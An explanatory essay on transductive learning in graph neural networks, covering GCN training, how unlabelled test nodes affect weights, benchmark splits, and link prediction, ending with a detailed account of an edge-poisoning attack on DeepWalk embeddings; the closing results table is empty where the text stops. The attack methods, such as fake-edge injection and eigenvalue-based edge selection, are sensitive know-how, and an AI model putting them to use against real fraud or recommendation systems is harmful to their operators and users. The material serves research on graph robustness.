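# Transductive learning on graphs, and whether it makes poisoning the main practical attack on graph neural networks

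## Graphs, graph neural networks and the two prediction tasks

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of items and the connections between them. Researchers have applied these models to interacting proteins, papers that cite one another and customers of online shops. Some of these graphs include people with a reason to cheat, and since 2018 researchers have studied how an attacker can cause a model to make mistakes by changing the graph. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before the model is trained on it, while in an evasion attack, the attacker changes the data after training and the model stays fixed.

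In most experiments on graphs, the items whose labels the model must predict are already in the graph during training, which researchers call transductive learning. Many researchers infer from this that poisoning is the realistic threat and that evasion is mostly an artefact of how the experiments are set up. Others reply that real graphs grow and that operators apply trained models to new items. The dispute depends on how these models train and predict, so this section explains that first.

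### The graph as data

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a social network, each account is a node and each friendship is an edge. Suppose the company that runs the network has investigated a few accounts and knows whether each is fraudulent or honest. Those accounts are labelled nodes, and the rest, usually the great majority, are unlabelled.

The rest of the data is stored in two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, and an entry is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per property, such as account age or posts per day. Friendship is mutual, so A is symmetric and the graph is undirected. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou et al., 2018) contrasts this with Twitter, where one user can follow another without being followed back. It also distinguishes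 static graphs, such as the structure of a drug molecule, from dynamic ones, such as social networks.

### Message passing and the graph convolutional network

An account's connections may reveal much more about it than its own features do. Graph neural networks use these connections through message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) set out the general form of this scheme and used it to predict the properties of molecules. Each node v has a representation h_v, a list of numbers that at first is just the node's features. In every round, the network computes a message to v from each neighbour w and adds the messages up, m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), where e_vw holds any features of the edge itself. It then computes a new representation for v, U(h_v, m_v). Training determines the functions M and U.

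Most of the attack literature uses one simple member of this family, the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers, which means two rounds of messages, the whole model fits on a line:

Z = softmax(Â · ReLU(Â X W1) · W2)

The innermost product, X W1, turns each node's features into a shorter list of numbers, where W1 is a matrix of learned weights. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's list with a weighted sum of its own list and those of its neighbours. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer combines neighbours' lists again and uses a second weight matrix, W2, to give each node one score per class. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, so row v of Z might be 0.9 for honest and 0.1 for fraudulent.

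To build Â, the matrix that represents the graph, Kipf and Welling first add 1 to every diagonal entry of A, so that each node counts as its own neighbour and keeps its own information. They then divide each entry (i, j) by √(d_i d_j), where d_i is the degree of node i, the number of its neighbours including itself. For an account with three friends (d = 4), a message from a friend who knows nobody else (d = 2) gets weight 1/√8, or about 0.35, while a message from a friend with 99 friends (d = 100) gets 1/√400, or 0.05. Without some such scaling, nodes with many neighbours would dominate the sums.

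To train the model, the operator adjusts W1 and W2 so as to reduce the loss

L = − Σ ln Z_{v,c_v}, summed over labelled nodes v only,

where c_v is the known class of v. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the right class at each labelled node. Unlabelled nodes contribute no term of their own, though their edges and features enter through Â and X at every step of training.

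Kipf and Welling tested how much the edges help by comparing their GCN with a plain network that reads each node's features in isolation. On Cora, a graph of scientific papers and their citations, the GCN classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly and the plain network 55.1%. On Pubmed, another citation graph, the gap was much smaller, 79.0% against 71.4%. Much of the improvement seems to come from the first round of messages. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 70.8% for a one-layer GCN and 79.8% for a two-layer one, against 53.1% and 55.9% for plain networks of the same depths.

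The advantage is less reliable when labels are plentiful. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, trained on labels for 30% of the nodes. On Cora, the GCN got 76.2% and the plain network 67.8%, but on the citation graph Citeseer the plain network did better, with 70.4% against 67.5%. A plain network never reads the edges, so changing them cannot affect it, and Gosch and colleagues therefore treat its accuracy as the baseline that any defence against edge changes has to beat.

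### Node classification and link prediction

The task described so far is node classification, in which a model uses the graph, the features and the labels of some nodes to predict the labels of the rest. Most of the attack literature is about this task.

In link prediction, the model estimates the probability p(u, v | G, X) that an edge joins nodes u and v, where G is the graph the model can see. Friend recommendation is a familiar example. To test a model, researchers hide some of the edges of a known graph and check whether the model scores the hidden edges above pairs that have no edge. Li, Shomer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, found no agreed way of doing this, even for the standard citation graphs. Some papers train on 85% of the edges, validate on 5% and test on 10%, while others split them 70/10/20.

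The choice of non-edges matters more than the split. Researchers usually draw them at random, and two random nodes in a large graph are usually unrelated, so the test is easy. On Cora, a GCN reached an AUC of 95.0%, meaning that a true edge outscored a random non-edge about 95 times in 100. The same GCN scored 32.5% on mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the true edge's rank and so rewards placing it near the top. An old formula that counts shared neighbours, giving less weight to those with many connections, scored 31.9%. Li and colleagues propose harder non-edges that share a node with the true edge. This is closer to the task of a friend recommender, which must rank candidates for one particular user.

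### The benchmark graphs

Most of the evidence about attacks comes from a few small graphs. In the citation graphs, a node is a document, an edge is a citation with its direction dropped, the features record which words the document contains, and the class is its topic. The attack papers mostly follow *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), which kept only each graph's largest connected component, the largest set of nodes that are all linked by paths. This is why Citeseer has two sizes in the table. Cora-ML is a different version of Cora, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

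| Graph | Version | Nodes | Edges | Nodes with training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Kipf and Welling | 2,708 | 5,429 | 140 |
| Citeseer | Kipf and Welling | 3,327 | 4,732 | 120 |
| Pubmed | Kipf and Welling | 19,717 | 44,338 | 60 |
| Cora-ML | Zügner and colleagues | 2,810 | 7,981 | about 280 |
| Citeseer | Zügner and colleagues | 2,110 | 3,757 | about 210 |
| PolBlogs | Zügner and colleagues | 1,222 | 16,714 | about 120 |
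| ogbn-arxiv | Gosch and colleagues | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 9,600 |

Researchers deliberately train these networks on few labels. Kipf and Welling used 20 per class, or 0.3% of the nodes in Pubmed. Their network for Cora has about 23,000 weights (from 1,433 features, 16 hidden units and 7 classes) and is trained on 140 labelled papers. Zügner and colleagues labelled 20% of the nodes but set aside half of those to decide when to stop training. For comparison, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, has 50,000 labelled training examples.

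The same graphs are still in use. Gosch and colleagues ran their main experiments on Cora-ML, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed in 2026, and only one of their two certificates, the one against altered labels, scaled to ogbn-arxiv. Results about attacks on graph neural networks therefore come largely from graphs of a few thousand papers, of which a few hundred have known topics.

### What an attacker can change, and to what end

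*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) sorts the changes an attacker can make into three kinds: altering the features of existing nodes, adding or deleting edges between them, and injecting new nodes connected to old ones. Its examples are fraudsters who fake connections with high-credit customers to pass a credit check, and spammers who create fake followers to spread a false story. An attacker who poisons the data can also flip the labels of training nodes, which Gosch and colleagues count separately from edge changes.

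A budget limits how much an attacker can change the graph, because an attacker who could rewrite all of it could produce any prediction. Zügner and colleagues count each flipped feature and each added or removed edge as one change, and allow at most Δ changes in total. For node injection, the natural limits are the number of fake nodes and the number of edges they bring. *JANUS* (2025), a paper on stealthy injection attacks, uses both.

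An attack budget can be small relative to the whole graph but large relative to a single node. In Cora-ML, five edge changes are less than 0.1% of the edges, but the average node has between five and six neighbours, so five deletions could cut it off from almost all of them.

An attacker usually has one of two goals. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a wrong prediction for a particular node, called the target, such as a fraudulent account that the attacker wants classified as honest. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants to lower accuracy across the graph. Zügner and colleagues also distinguish targets from attacker nodes, which are the nodes the attacker controls. They call an attack direct if the attacker edits the target itself, and an influencer attack if the attacker can edit only other nodes, such as a few hijacked accounts near the target.

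Not every attacker can make every change on this list. A spammer, for example, can open accounts at will but can hardly delete a friendship between two strangers. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, cautions that many attacks assume a freedom to rewrite arbitrary edges that real adversaries may lack. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) attributes recent work's move toward node injection to the same difficulty.

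### How a change at one node reaches another

Influencer attacks have no counterpart among evasion attacks on ordinary image classifiers. A trained image classifier computes its answer from the input picture alone, so an attacker who wants a picture misclassified has to alter that picture. Zügner and colleagues note that indirect influence on such classifiers is possible only through poisoning, where an altered training picture changes the weights, which affect every prediction. A graph neural network's prediction for a node also depends on the node's surroundings, so indirect influence is possible even when the weights are fixed.

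A chain of three accounts shows how one account can affect the prediction for another it isn't connected to. Suppose a is the target, b is its only friend, and c is a friend of b but not of a. Counting each node as its own neighbour, a and c have d = 2 and b has d = 3. In the first layer, b takes in c's features with weight 1/√6, and in the second, a takes in b's new representation with weight 1/√6. Leaving ReLU aside, c's features reach a with weight 1/6, so if c's owner rewrites c's profile, the prediction for a shifts.

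Suppose an attacker creates a fake account and befriends b. This raises b's d to 4 and lowers the weight of c's features at a from 1/6 to 1/8. The fake account's features, which the attacker chooses, also reach a with weight 1/8, the same weight as the features of the genuine account c. The attacker has done this with one new edge, without changing a itself or retraining the model.

Each layer of a graph neural network passes information one step along the edges, so in a two-layer network with fixed weights, the prediction for a node depends only on its two-hop neighbourhood. A change confined to nodes farther away can alter that prediction only by changing the weights during training.

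## How unlabelled test nodes take part in training

A GCN's loss has no term for the test nodes, but some of their features and edges still affect the weights. The size of this effect depends on a test node's position in the graph and on how the operator trains the model. Training with access to the unlabelled test nodes is called transductive learning, a term that is older than graph neural networks and has several senses.

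### Where the term comes from

Vladimir Vapnik developed transductive inference in the 1970s and describes it in a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, eds., 2006). A learner receives ℓ labelled items and k unlabelled test items, and has to label those k items with as few errors as possible. In inductive learning, the learner has to find a rule that covers every item that could turn up.

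Vapnik advises against solving a general problem as a step towards solving a narrower one. For example, a clinic that has to diagnose fifty patients does not need a rule for all future patients. In work from 1977, he and Sterin used data from one medical clinic to classify the patients of another, and he reports that transduction significantly improved the results. He also gives the example of a handwritten zip code, where a program may recognise the digits better together than one at a time because one person wrote them all.

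Knowing the test items also allows a tighter guarantee. If two rules agree on every training and test item, the learner has no reason to distinguish between them, so it only has to compare the different labellings that its rules can produce. Call the number of these labellings N. Suppose there are as many test items as training items, and chance decides which are which. Then with probability 1 − η, every rule satisfies

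test error ≤ training error + √((ln N − ln η) / ℓ)

N depends on where the test items lie, so they affect the guarantee even though their labels are hidden. Only the split into training and test items is random. Vapnik notes that the result therefore still holds when the items are not drawn independently, although "probability" then means something different. This helps with graphs, where linked nodes are rarely independent. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) credits Oono and Suzuki (2020) with the first transductive error bound for node classification.

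It is less clear whether the narrower problem is easier in practice. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), finds ample evidence that transductive methods gain from the extra unlabelled data, but no experiment that isolates a gain from solving the narrower problem. The book's own benchmark also showed no systematic advantage for transductive methods.

### How it differs from semi-supervised learning

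Semi-supervised learning means training on a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones, which need not be the test items. A company could train on this month's unlabelled accounts and use the model only on accounts opened next month, which would be semi-supervised and inductive. The same training run would be transductive if the company wanted predictions only for this month's accounts.

Experts have disagreed about what makes a method transductive. Chapelle and his co-editors end their book with an invented conversation between three researchers, A, B and C, based on real discussions with Vapnik and others. Researcher A calls a method transductive if its solution depends on the test points, while B defines transduction by its goal of predicting only at the given points.

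Their test case is the transductive support vector machine. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the labelled points, and the transductive version keeps the boundary away from the unlabelled points too. This boundary can classify any new point, so A calls the method semi-supervised and inductive, despite its name. The tutorial slides *Inductive Semi-supervised Learning* classify it the same way. They also repeat Zhu's (2005) analogy, in which transductive learning is a take-home exam and inductive learning is an in-class exam.

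A also proposes turning any transductive method into an inductive one by adding each new item to the data as an unlabelled point, rerunning the whole method and reading off the label. B replies that the argument fails once there is more than one unlabelled point. On a social network, A's procedure would mean retraining whenever someone opens an account. *InducT-GCN* (2022), a paper on classifying texts with graph networks, objects that a model which must be retrained for each new document hasn't really generalised to unseen ones.

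### Three questions behind one word

In writing about graphs, "transductive" can refer to whether the test nodes lie in the training graph (visibility), whether the operator can apply the fitted weights to a node absent from that graph (reuse), or whether the operator trains again when the graph changes (refitting). Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

Most definitions concern whether the test nodes are visible during training. *Training-free Graph Neural Networks and the Power of Labels as Features* (2024) defines transductive node classification as taking one graph with labels for some of its nodes and predicting labels for all the rest. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024) gives the example of predicting each author's field in a co-author network. In the transductive version, the model trains on the whole graph for 2000–2007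 with the test authors' fields withheld. In the inductive version, it trains on the graph for 2000–2004 and is tested on a separate graph for 2005–2007.

Other descriptions move from whether test nodes are visible during training to whether the trained model can be reused on new nodes. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, define the transductive setting by its fixed graph, then add that transductive models are limited in their ability to generalise to new nodes. This is true of some models but doesn't follow from the definition. *Graph Neural Networks for Node-Level Predictions* (2020) more carefully states that the learning algorithm "might need to be applied again" when new samples arrive.

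*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the transductive and inductive settings by how each is scored. For a graph with n nodes, m of them labelled, the transductive score is the number of errors on the n − m unlabelled nodes, which were in the graph from the start. The inductive score is the expected number of errors on new nodes over the ways the graph might grow. Neither formula specifies the form of the model or the operator's habits.

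### How a hidden-label node changes the weights

A test node's features can reach the loss through a labelled neighbour. In a GCN with one layer and one weight matrix W, the prediction for a labelled node v is softmax(Σ Â_vu x_u W), where the sum runs over v and its neighbours and x_u holds the features of node u. Training adjusts W against the gradient of the loss, which for this one node is

∂L/∂W = (Σ_u Â_vu x_u)ᵀ (Z_v − Y_v)

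Y_v has a 1 for v's true class and a 0 for every other class, so the second factor is the prediction error at v. The first factor is a weighted sum of the features of v and its neighbours, whether or not those neighbours have labels. Suppose v is a known fraudster with three friends, one of whom is a test account that also has three friends. Both have d = 4, so the test account's features have weight 1/4. If that account posts 200 times a day, it adds 50 to the posting rate the model uses for v, and training strengthens the link between frequent posting and fraud accordingly.

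*Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* identifies this averaging as Laplacian smoothing, an older technique that replaces each point's values with a weighted average over the point and its neighbours. Nodes in the same tightly linked cluster end up with similar features, which makes them easier to classify. Many of the features being averaged come from unlabelled nodes. Kipf and Welling trained on only a few labels, "but all feature vectors".

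A test node's edges affect training through the degree normalisation, independently of the node's features. If a new test account befriends the fraudster v, the weight of v's own features in the aggregation at v falls from 1/4 to 1/5, even if the new account's profile is blank.

Self-training has a more direct effect, because it gives the test node a term in the loss. The idea dates from the 1960s. An operator trains a model on the labelled items, uses it to predict labels for unlabelled ones, and trains again with those predictions as if they were true. In the version that Gosch and Geisler's paper describes for graphs, the operator first trains a model in the ordinary way and then trains a fresh one on all nodes, with the loss

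L = − Σ ln Z_{v,c_v} (labelled nodes) − Σ ln Z_{v,ĉ_v} (unlabelled nodes)

where ĉ_v is the class that the first model predicted for v. Every test node now pulls on the weights, wherever it lies.

Some older graph methods also included unlabelled nodes in the loss, without using predicted labels. They added a penalty λ Σ A_ij ‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖², which is large when a model f gives different outputs to linked nodes. The sum has a term for every edge, including edges between two unlabelled nodes. Kipf and Welling dropped this penalty because it assumes that linked nodes tend to share a class, and used the edges through Â instead. Unlabelled nodes therefore affect the training of a plain GCN through feature mixing and degree normalisation, but not through self-training or the edge penalty.

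Added loss terms can raise accuracy substantially. *Classifying Nodes in Graphs without GNNs* (2024) describes a classifier that does not use message passing. Its basic version reached 65.3% accuracy on Cora. A consistency loss that also covers unlabelled nodes raised this to 73.6%, and repeated rounds of training with predicted labels raised it to 78.4%.

Test nodes can also affect training in two ways that are easy to miss. The first is through validation nodes, whose labels the operator uses to tune the model and decide when to stop training. Kipf and Welling stop once the loss on 500 validation nodes has not fallen for ten rounds in a row. The final weights depend on when training stops, so a test node next to a validation node can affect them even if it is far from any training label. The second occurs when researchers construct the graph themselves. *InducT-GCN* points out that TextGCN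 and similar text classifiers build a single graph from all the documents, including the test documents, so the words in the test documents influence the learned model.

### A path of six nodes

A two-layer GCN trained on the path 1–2–3–4–5–6, with only node 1 labelled, shows how far these effects reach. One label is too few to learn anything useful, but enough to trace which parts of the graph enter the loss.

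The end nodes have d = 2 and the others d = 3. If we ignore the ReLU, the first row of Â² gives the weight of each node's features in the prediction for node 1: 0.417 for node 1, 0.340 for node 2, 0.136 for node 3 and zero for nodes 4 to 6. The loss has a term for node 1 only, so it doesn't depend on the features of nodes 4 to 6. Their owners could change those features in any way without affecting the trained parameters W1 and W2.

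The edge 3–4 does enter the loss. The weight of node 3's features at node 1 is

1/√(2·3) × 1/√(3·3) = 0.136

Without edge 3–4, node 3 has d = 2, and the weight becomes 1/√(2·3) × 1/√(3·2) = 0.167. Adding the edge lowers node 3's influence on training by about 18%. Node 4 therefore takes part in training through its edge to node 3, but its features play no role. Edges 4–5 and 5–6 do not affect the weights.

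With another training method, the same path gives different answers:

| Training method | Features of node 3 | Features of node 4 | Features of nodes 5, 6 | Edge 3–4 | Edge 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | no | no | no | no | no |
| Two-layer GCN | yes | no | no | yes, via node 3's degree | no |
| Three-layer GCN | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Plain network with edge penalty | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
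| Two-layer GCN with self-training | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

How much a test node affects training thus depends on its distance from the labelled training nodes. In a GCN with L layers, a test node's features enter the loss if it is within L steps of a labelled training node. At L + 1 steps, only its edges affect the loss, by changing its neighbours' degrees. A test node farther away has no effect unless it is close enough to a validation node to affect when training stops.

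In Pubmed, many test nodes may lie outside the two-hop neighbourhoods of the labelled training nodes. The graph has 60 labelled training nodes and an average of 4.5 neighbours per node. If every node had the average number of neighbours, a two-hop neighbourhood would contain about 21 nodes, and the 60 neighbourhoods together would contain at most 1,275, or 6% of the graph. Heavily cited papers make the true figure higher, but even three times as many nodes would be only a fifth of the graph. By the same rough count, the neighbourhoods of the 500 validation nodes could cover about half of the graph.

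*Deeper Insights* treats this short reach as a weakness of the GCN. In its experiments on Cora, the GCN's accuracy fell much faster as labels were removed than that of label propagation, a simpler method that spreads labels across the whole graph. The paper proposes self-training as one remedy, and this would also bring the distant test nodes into the loss.

### Hard cases for the definition

Label propagation is the clearest example of a transductive method. In its usual form, labelled nodes keep fixed scores, and each unlabelled node repeatedly takes the average of its neighbours' scores until the scores stop changing. Suppose node 1 on the path is a known fraudster with score 1, and node 6 is known to be honest and has score 0. Nodes 2 to 5 then settle at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Cutting the edge 3–4 changes these scores to 1, 1, 0 and 0. The method learns no weights, and the computation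 that uses the labels also produces the predictions, so it leaves no fitted model to apply to another graph. An operator can still score a newcomer by averaging its neighbours' stored scores, and the chapter on label propagation in Chapelle and colleagues' book has a section called "From Transduction to Induction".

Training a GCN produces two weight matrices whose sizes don't depend on the number of nodes. On Cora, W1 has one row for each of the 1,433 features, so it can be applied to 2,708 papers or 5,000. If new papers arrive, the operator can extend A and X, recompute Â and apply the old weights. The training was transductive if the aim was to label the original papers, but the fitted model can be used inductively, much like the transductive support vector machine.

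Whether a trained GCN can be reused on new nodes depends on the dataset's features. Kipf and Welling tested their GCN on NELL, a graph of entities and the relations between them, and gave each of its 55,864 relation nodes a separate feature that is 1 for that node and 0 for all others. W1, the first layer's weight matrix, therefore has a row for every relation node. A new relation node would need a new row, whose values training has not set, so the trained model is tied to the relation nodes in its training graph.

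By contrast, Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec designed GraphSAGE in 2017 to compute representations for nodes that were absent from training, and it is often used as the standard example of an inductive model. But an operator can also train it on a fixed graph that includes the test nodes, as Podhajski and colleagues do when they use it alongside the GCN in their transductive experiments. The test nodes' features and edges then enter training just as they do for a GCN. Even for an inductive model, whether test nodes are visible during training depends on the training graph.

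Removing the test nodes from the training graph makes training inductive, whatever the model. *SCNode* (2024) points out that researchers can convert any transductive dataset by deleting the test nodes and all their edges before training and restoring them afterwards. The test nodes then have no influence on the learned parameters. The conversion creates a small mismatch between training and prediction. In the path example, if nodes 4 to 6 are the test nodes, the model trains with a weight of 0.167 between nodes 1 and 3 but predicts with 0.136 after the test nodes are restored.

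Researchers don't always remove all test nodes from the training graph. *Classifying Nodes in Graphs without GNNs* includes what it calls an inductive setting, in which part of the test set stays in the graph. These observed test nodes are used in the consistency loss and may receive predicted labels. The unseen test nodes and their edges are left out. The reported accuracy combines both groups, so readers can't tell from it how well the model does on unseen nodes alone.

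The hardest case to categorize as transductive or inductive is a graph that keeps the same nodes but changes after training. The test nodes were visible during training, but in a different state from the one in which the model has to classify them. Gosch, Geisler and their co-authors argue that this is strictly an inductive setting, because the changes were unknown during training. In their view, a researcher who trains on Cora and then lets an attacker rewire it before prediction is no longer working in the transductive setting, even though no papers have been added to the graph.

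### How the benchmarks made this the default

Kipf and Welling took their splits of the citation graphs from a 2016 paper by Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov on a method called Planetoid. Each split uses 20 training nodes per class, 500 validation nodes and 1,000 test nodes from one graph. Their GCN trains on the entire graph in every round, which was practical because such small graphs fit in memory. Planetoid had a transductive and an inductive variant, and Kipf and Welling compared their model with whichever did better on each dataset. *Training-free Graph Neural Networks* attributes the popularity of the transductive setting to the GCN, a later model called GAT, and the benchmarks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed.

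These splits don't fit Vapnik's definition exactly, because some unlabelled nodes are used in training but never count towards the score. On Cora, these are the 1,068 of 2,708 papers that are in none of the three groups. On Pubmed, there are 18,157 of them, or 92% of the graph, and the test nodes make up only 5%. The task is as much semi-supervised as transductive, and Kipf and Welling call it semi-supervised in their title.

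There was also a practical reason to keep the graph whole. *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) recommends transductive methods where it is hard to separate training and test data without introducing biases, as it is in a small citation graph. If the 1,000 test papers in Cora were a random sample, removing them would leave only about 40% of the edges, because the probability that neither end of an edge is a test paper is about (1,708/2,708)². The model would then train on a much sparser graph than the one it is tested on. On Pubmed, the same calculation leaves about 90% of the edges, so this reason is much weaker there.

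The gains from training on the whole graph are hard to measure from published results. Podhajski and colleagues collect figures comparing Deep Graph Infomax, which trains a GCN without labels, with a GCN whose weights are random. In both cases, a classifier on top learns from the labels. Training improved accuracy by 13.0 points on Cora, 9.9 on Citeseer and 7.2 on Pubmed, all in the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, it added 0.7 points on a graph of Reddit posts and 1.2 on a collection of protein graphs. They attribute the difference to the test nodes' connections, which are available during training only in the transductive setting. But the two groups of results come from different datasets, so graph size or the number of labels could also account for much of the gap.

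Sun and colleagues call inductive learning the most realistic setting in machine learning, but research on attacks and defences started from transductive benchmarks. According to Gosch and Geisler's paper, this includes all the earlier work on adversarial training for graph networks, in which the operator trains the model on deliberately altered graphs so that it withstands changes made after training.

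## Why link prediction and node embeddings share the training graph

Researchers usually test a link predictor by hiding some edges but keeping the nodes at both ends in the training graph. An attacker who changes those nodes' other edges before training therefore changes the training data. Methods such as DeepWalk depend even more on the training graph because they learn a separate embedding (a list of numbers) for each node and can't score a new node without further training.

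### What the split hides

In *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (2016), Kipf and Welling removed 15% of the edges from Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, 5% for validation and 10% for testing, and added an equal number of randomly chosen non-edges to each set. They kept every node and all of its features. Later papers adopted this split, including *Rethinking Kernel Methods for Node Representation Learning on Graphs* (2019). *Variational Disentangled Graph Auto-Encoders for Link Prediction* (2023) makes the shared node set V explicit by defining the observed graph as (V, E_o) and the complete graph as (V, E_c).

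Most test nodes also keep most of their edges. The average paper in Cora has four, so it loses fewer than one when 15% of all edges are removed.

The remaining edges have two uses in training. Kipf and Welling's graph auto-encoder first runs a GCN on the features and the remaining edges to compute an embedding z_i for each node. It then scores each pair of nodes as

p_ij = σ(z_i · z_j)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. (In the variational version, the GCN outputs a probability distribution for each embedding.) The operator trains the model to reproduce the same edges that it received as input, with the loss

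L = − Σ [ w A_ij ln p_ij + (1 − A_ij) ln(1 − p_ij) ], summed over all pairs i, j.

Each remaining edge both carries messages between its end nodes and serves as a positive training example. The weight w keeps the many non-edges from outweighing the few edges. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) sets w to the number of non-edges divided by the number of edges, which is several hundred on Cora.

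The sum covers all pairs, including the test pairs. A hidden edge has A_ij = 0 in the training graph, so training pushes its score down as if it were a real non-edge, although with several hundred times less weight than a visible edge. Other methods compute the loss only on a chosen set of training pairs, so a test pair may have no term of its own, but its two nodes still take part in training through their other edges.

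In node classification, a test node far from every labelled node may have no effect on the weights. Link prediction removes this limit because the edges are the labels, so a test node with even one edge left in the training graph belongs to a training example. Suppose a spammer wants a friend recommender to suggest his account to a particular user, and befriends several of her friends. The next time the company trains the model, his new friendships will be both input and positive examples.

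### DeepWalk and one vector per node

Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, borrowed a technique for learning word vectors from text. They treat a random walk through the graph as a sentence and each node as a word. The method works as follows:

1. Give every node a vector of d random numbers.
2. From each node, take a walk of fixed length, moving at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. Repeat this several times per node.
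3. For each node v in a walk, list the nodes u that appear within w positions of it.
4. For each such pair, adjust v's vector Φ(v) to reduce −ln Pr(u | Φ(v)), so that it predicts u better.

On the path 1–2–3–4–5–6, for example, the walk 3, 4, 5, 4 with w = 1 pairs node 4 with nodes 3 and 5. After many walks, nodes with similar surroundings have similar vectors. Perozzi and his co-authors used 80 walks per node, w = 10 and d = 128 in their main experiments.

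DeepWalk uses neither labels nor node features. An operator can give the finished vectors to an ordinary classifier, or use them to score a pair of nodes by σ(z_u · z_v), as Kipf and Welling did when they compared DeepWalk with their variational graph auto-encoder. On Cora, DeepWalk had an AUC of 83.1% and the auto-encoder 91.4%. Without features, the auto-encoder scored 84.0%, so most of its advantage came from the features.

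If a node 7 joins the path next to node 6, DeepWalk has no vector for it and no rule for computing one, because nearly everything it has learned belongs to particular nodes. For the 1,138,499-user YouTube network in the original experiments, the vectors alone contain about 146 million learned numbers. Knowledge graphs store facts as typed edges, such as "Paris, capital of, France". The classic methods for embedding them also learn one vector per entity, so they have the same limitation.

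*Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), which introduced GraphSAGE, calls such methods "inherently transductive" because new nodes require further rounds of training. It also notes that the embeddings can drift when the operator retrains. The loss depends only on the vectors' positions relative to one another, so a second run can return the same arrangement rotated. A classifier fitted to the old vectors may then fail on the new ones.

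Adding a node doesn't require retraining from scratch, though. Perozzi and colleagues describe a streaming variant that reserves places for future nodes and updates the vectors with new walks from the part of the graph that has changed. This takes less computation, but the new vector still comes from training on the current graph, so an attacker who altered that graph beforehand has carried out a poisoning attack.

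After training, DeepWalk does not use the graph to score pairs of nodes it has already embedded. Each score depends only on the two nodes' stored vectors, so an attacker could rewire every edge without changing the score. Evasion through edge changes is therefore impossible until the operator updates the vectors.

### Poisoning DeepWalk

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, looked for the edge changes that do the most damage after retraining. They assume an attacker who knows the whole graph and the embedding method and can add or remove f edges. With A for the clean graph, A′ for the altered one and Z for the matrix of embeddings, the attacker's problem is

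maximise L(A′, Z*) over A′, where Z* = argmin_Z L(A′, Z)

The attacker wants an altered graph on which even the best possible embeddings fit badly. This is a bilevel problem, because the inner minimisation is the victim's own training. Testing each possible change directly would mean retraining every time, and Cora-ML has almost four million pairs of nodes. Gradients are also hard to use, because the random walks are sampled randomly and can't be differentiated.

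They avoid the inner problem with a result from *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (2017). Under certain assumptions, DeepWalk trained with negative sampling (a common shortcut that contrasts real pairs with random ones) is equivalent to approximating a matrix built from

M = vol / (T b) · (P + P² + … + P^T) D⁻¹

Here D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees and P = D⁻¹A, so entry (i, j) of P^r is the probability that a walk from i is at j after r steps. T is the window size (w above), b is the number of random pairs per real pair, and vol is the sum of all degrees. Multiplying by D⁻¹ corrects for walks reaching well-connected nodes often wherever they start. Entry (i, j) of M is large when walks from i reach j more often than expected from j's degree alone.

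The method then replaces entries below 1 with 1, takes logarithms and finds the best approximation that uses K numbers per node. Linear algebra gives this approximation directly. A matrix has a list of singular values, which measure how much of it each successive dimension accounts for, and the best approximation keeps the K largest. The remaining error is

L = √(σ²_{K+1} + σ²_{K+2} + … + σ²_N)

where N is the number of nodes. This is the loss after optimal training, computed without any training. The attacker now only has to find edges that increase the leftover singular values, which is a single-level problem.

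Recomputing the singular values for each candidate edge would still be slow, so Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate how they change. They solve A u = λ D u once on the clean graph, which gives a set of eigenvalues λ, each with an eigenvector u that has one entry per node. If the attacker adds or removes the edge between i and j, each eigenvalue changes by approximately

Δλ = ± (2 u_i u_j − λ (u_i² + u_j²))

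with a plus sign for adding and a minus sign for removing. For example, if λ = 0.8, u_i = 0.02 and u_j = −0.03, adding the edge lowers the eigenvalue by about 0.002. The calculation needs only two entries of each eigenvector, however large the graph is.

The attack uses the new eigenvalues to compute bounds on the singular values, leaving out the logarithm because no comparable formula exists for it. It then selects the f changes with the highest estimated loss. These shortcuts reduce accuracy only slightly. Over 20,000 candidate edges on Cora-ML, the estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss, compared with 0.11 for a gradient-based estimate, and the whole computation took seconds.

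In every experiment, DeepWalk was retrained on the altered graph before the damage was measured. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall. Average precision is high when the model ranks true edges above non-edges.

| Attacker's goal | Graph | Budget | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
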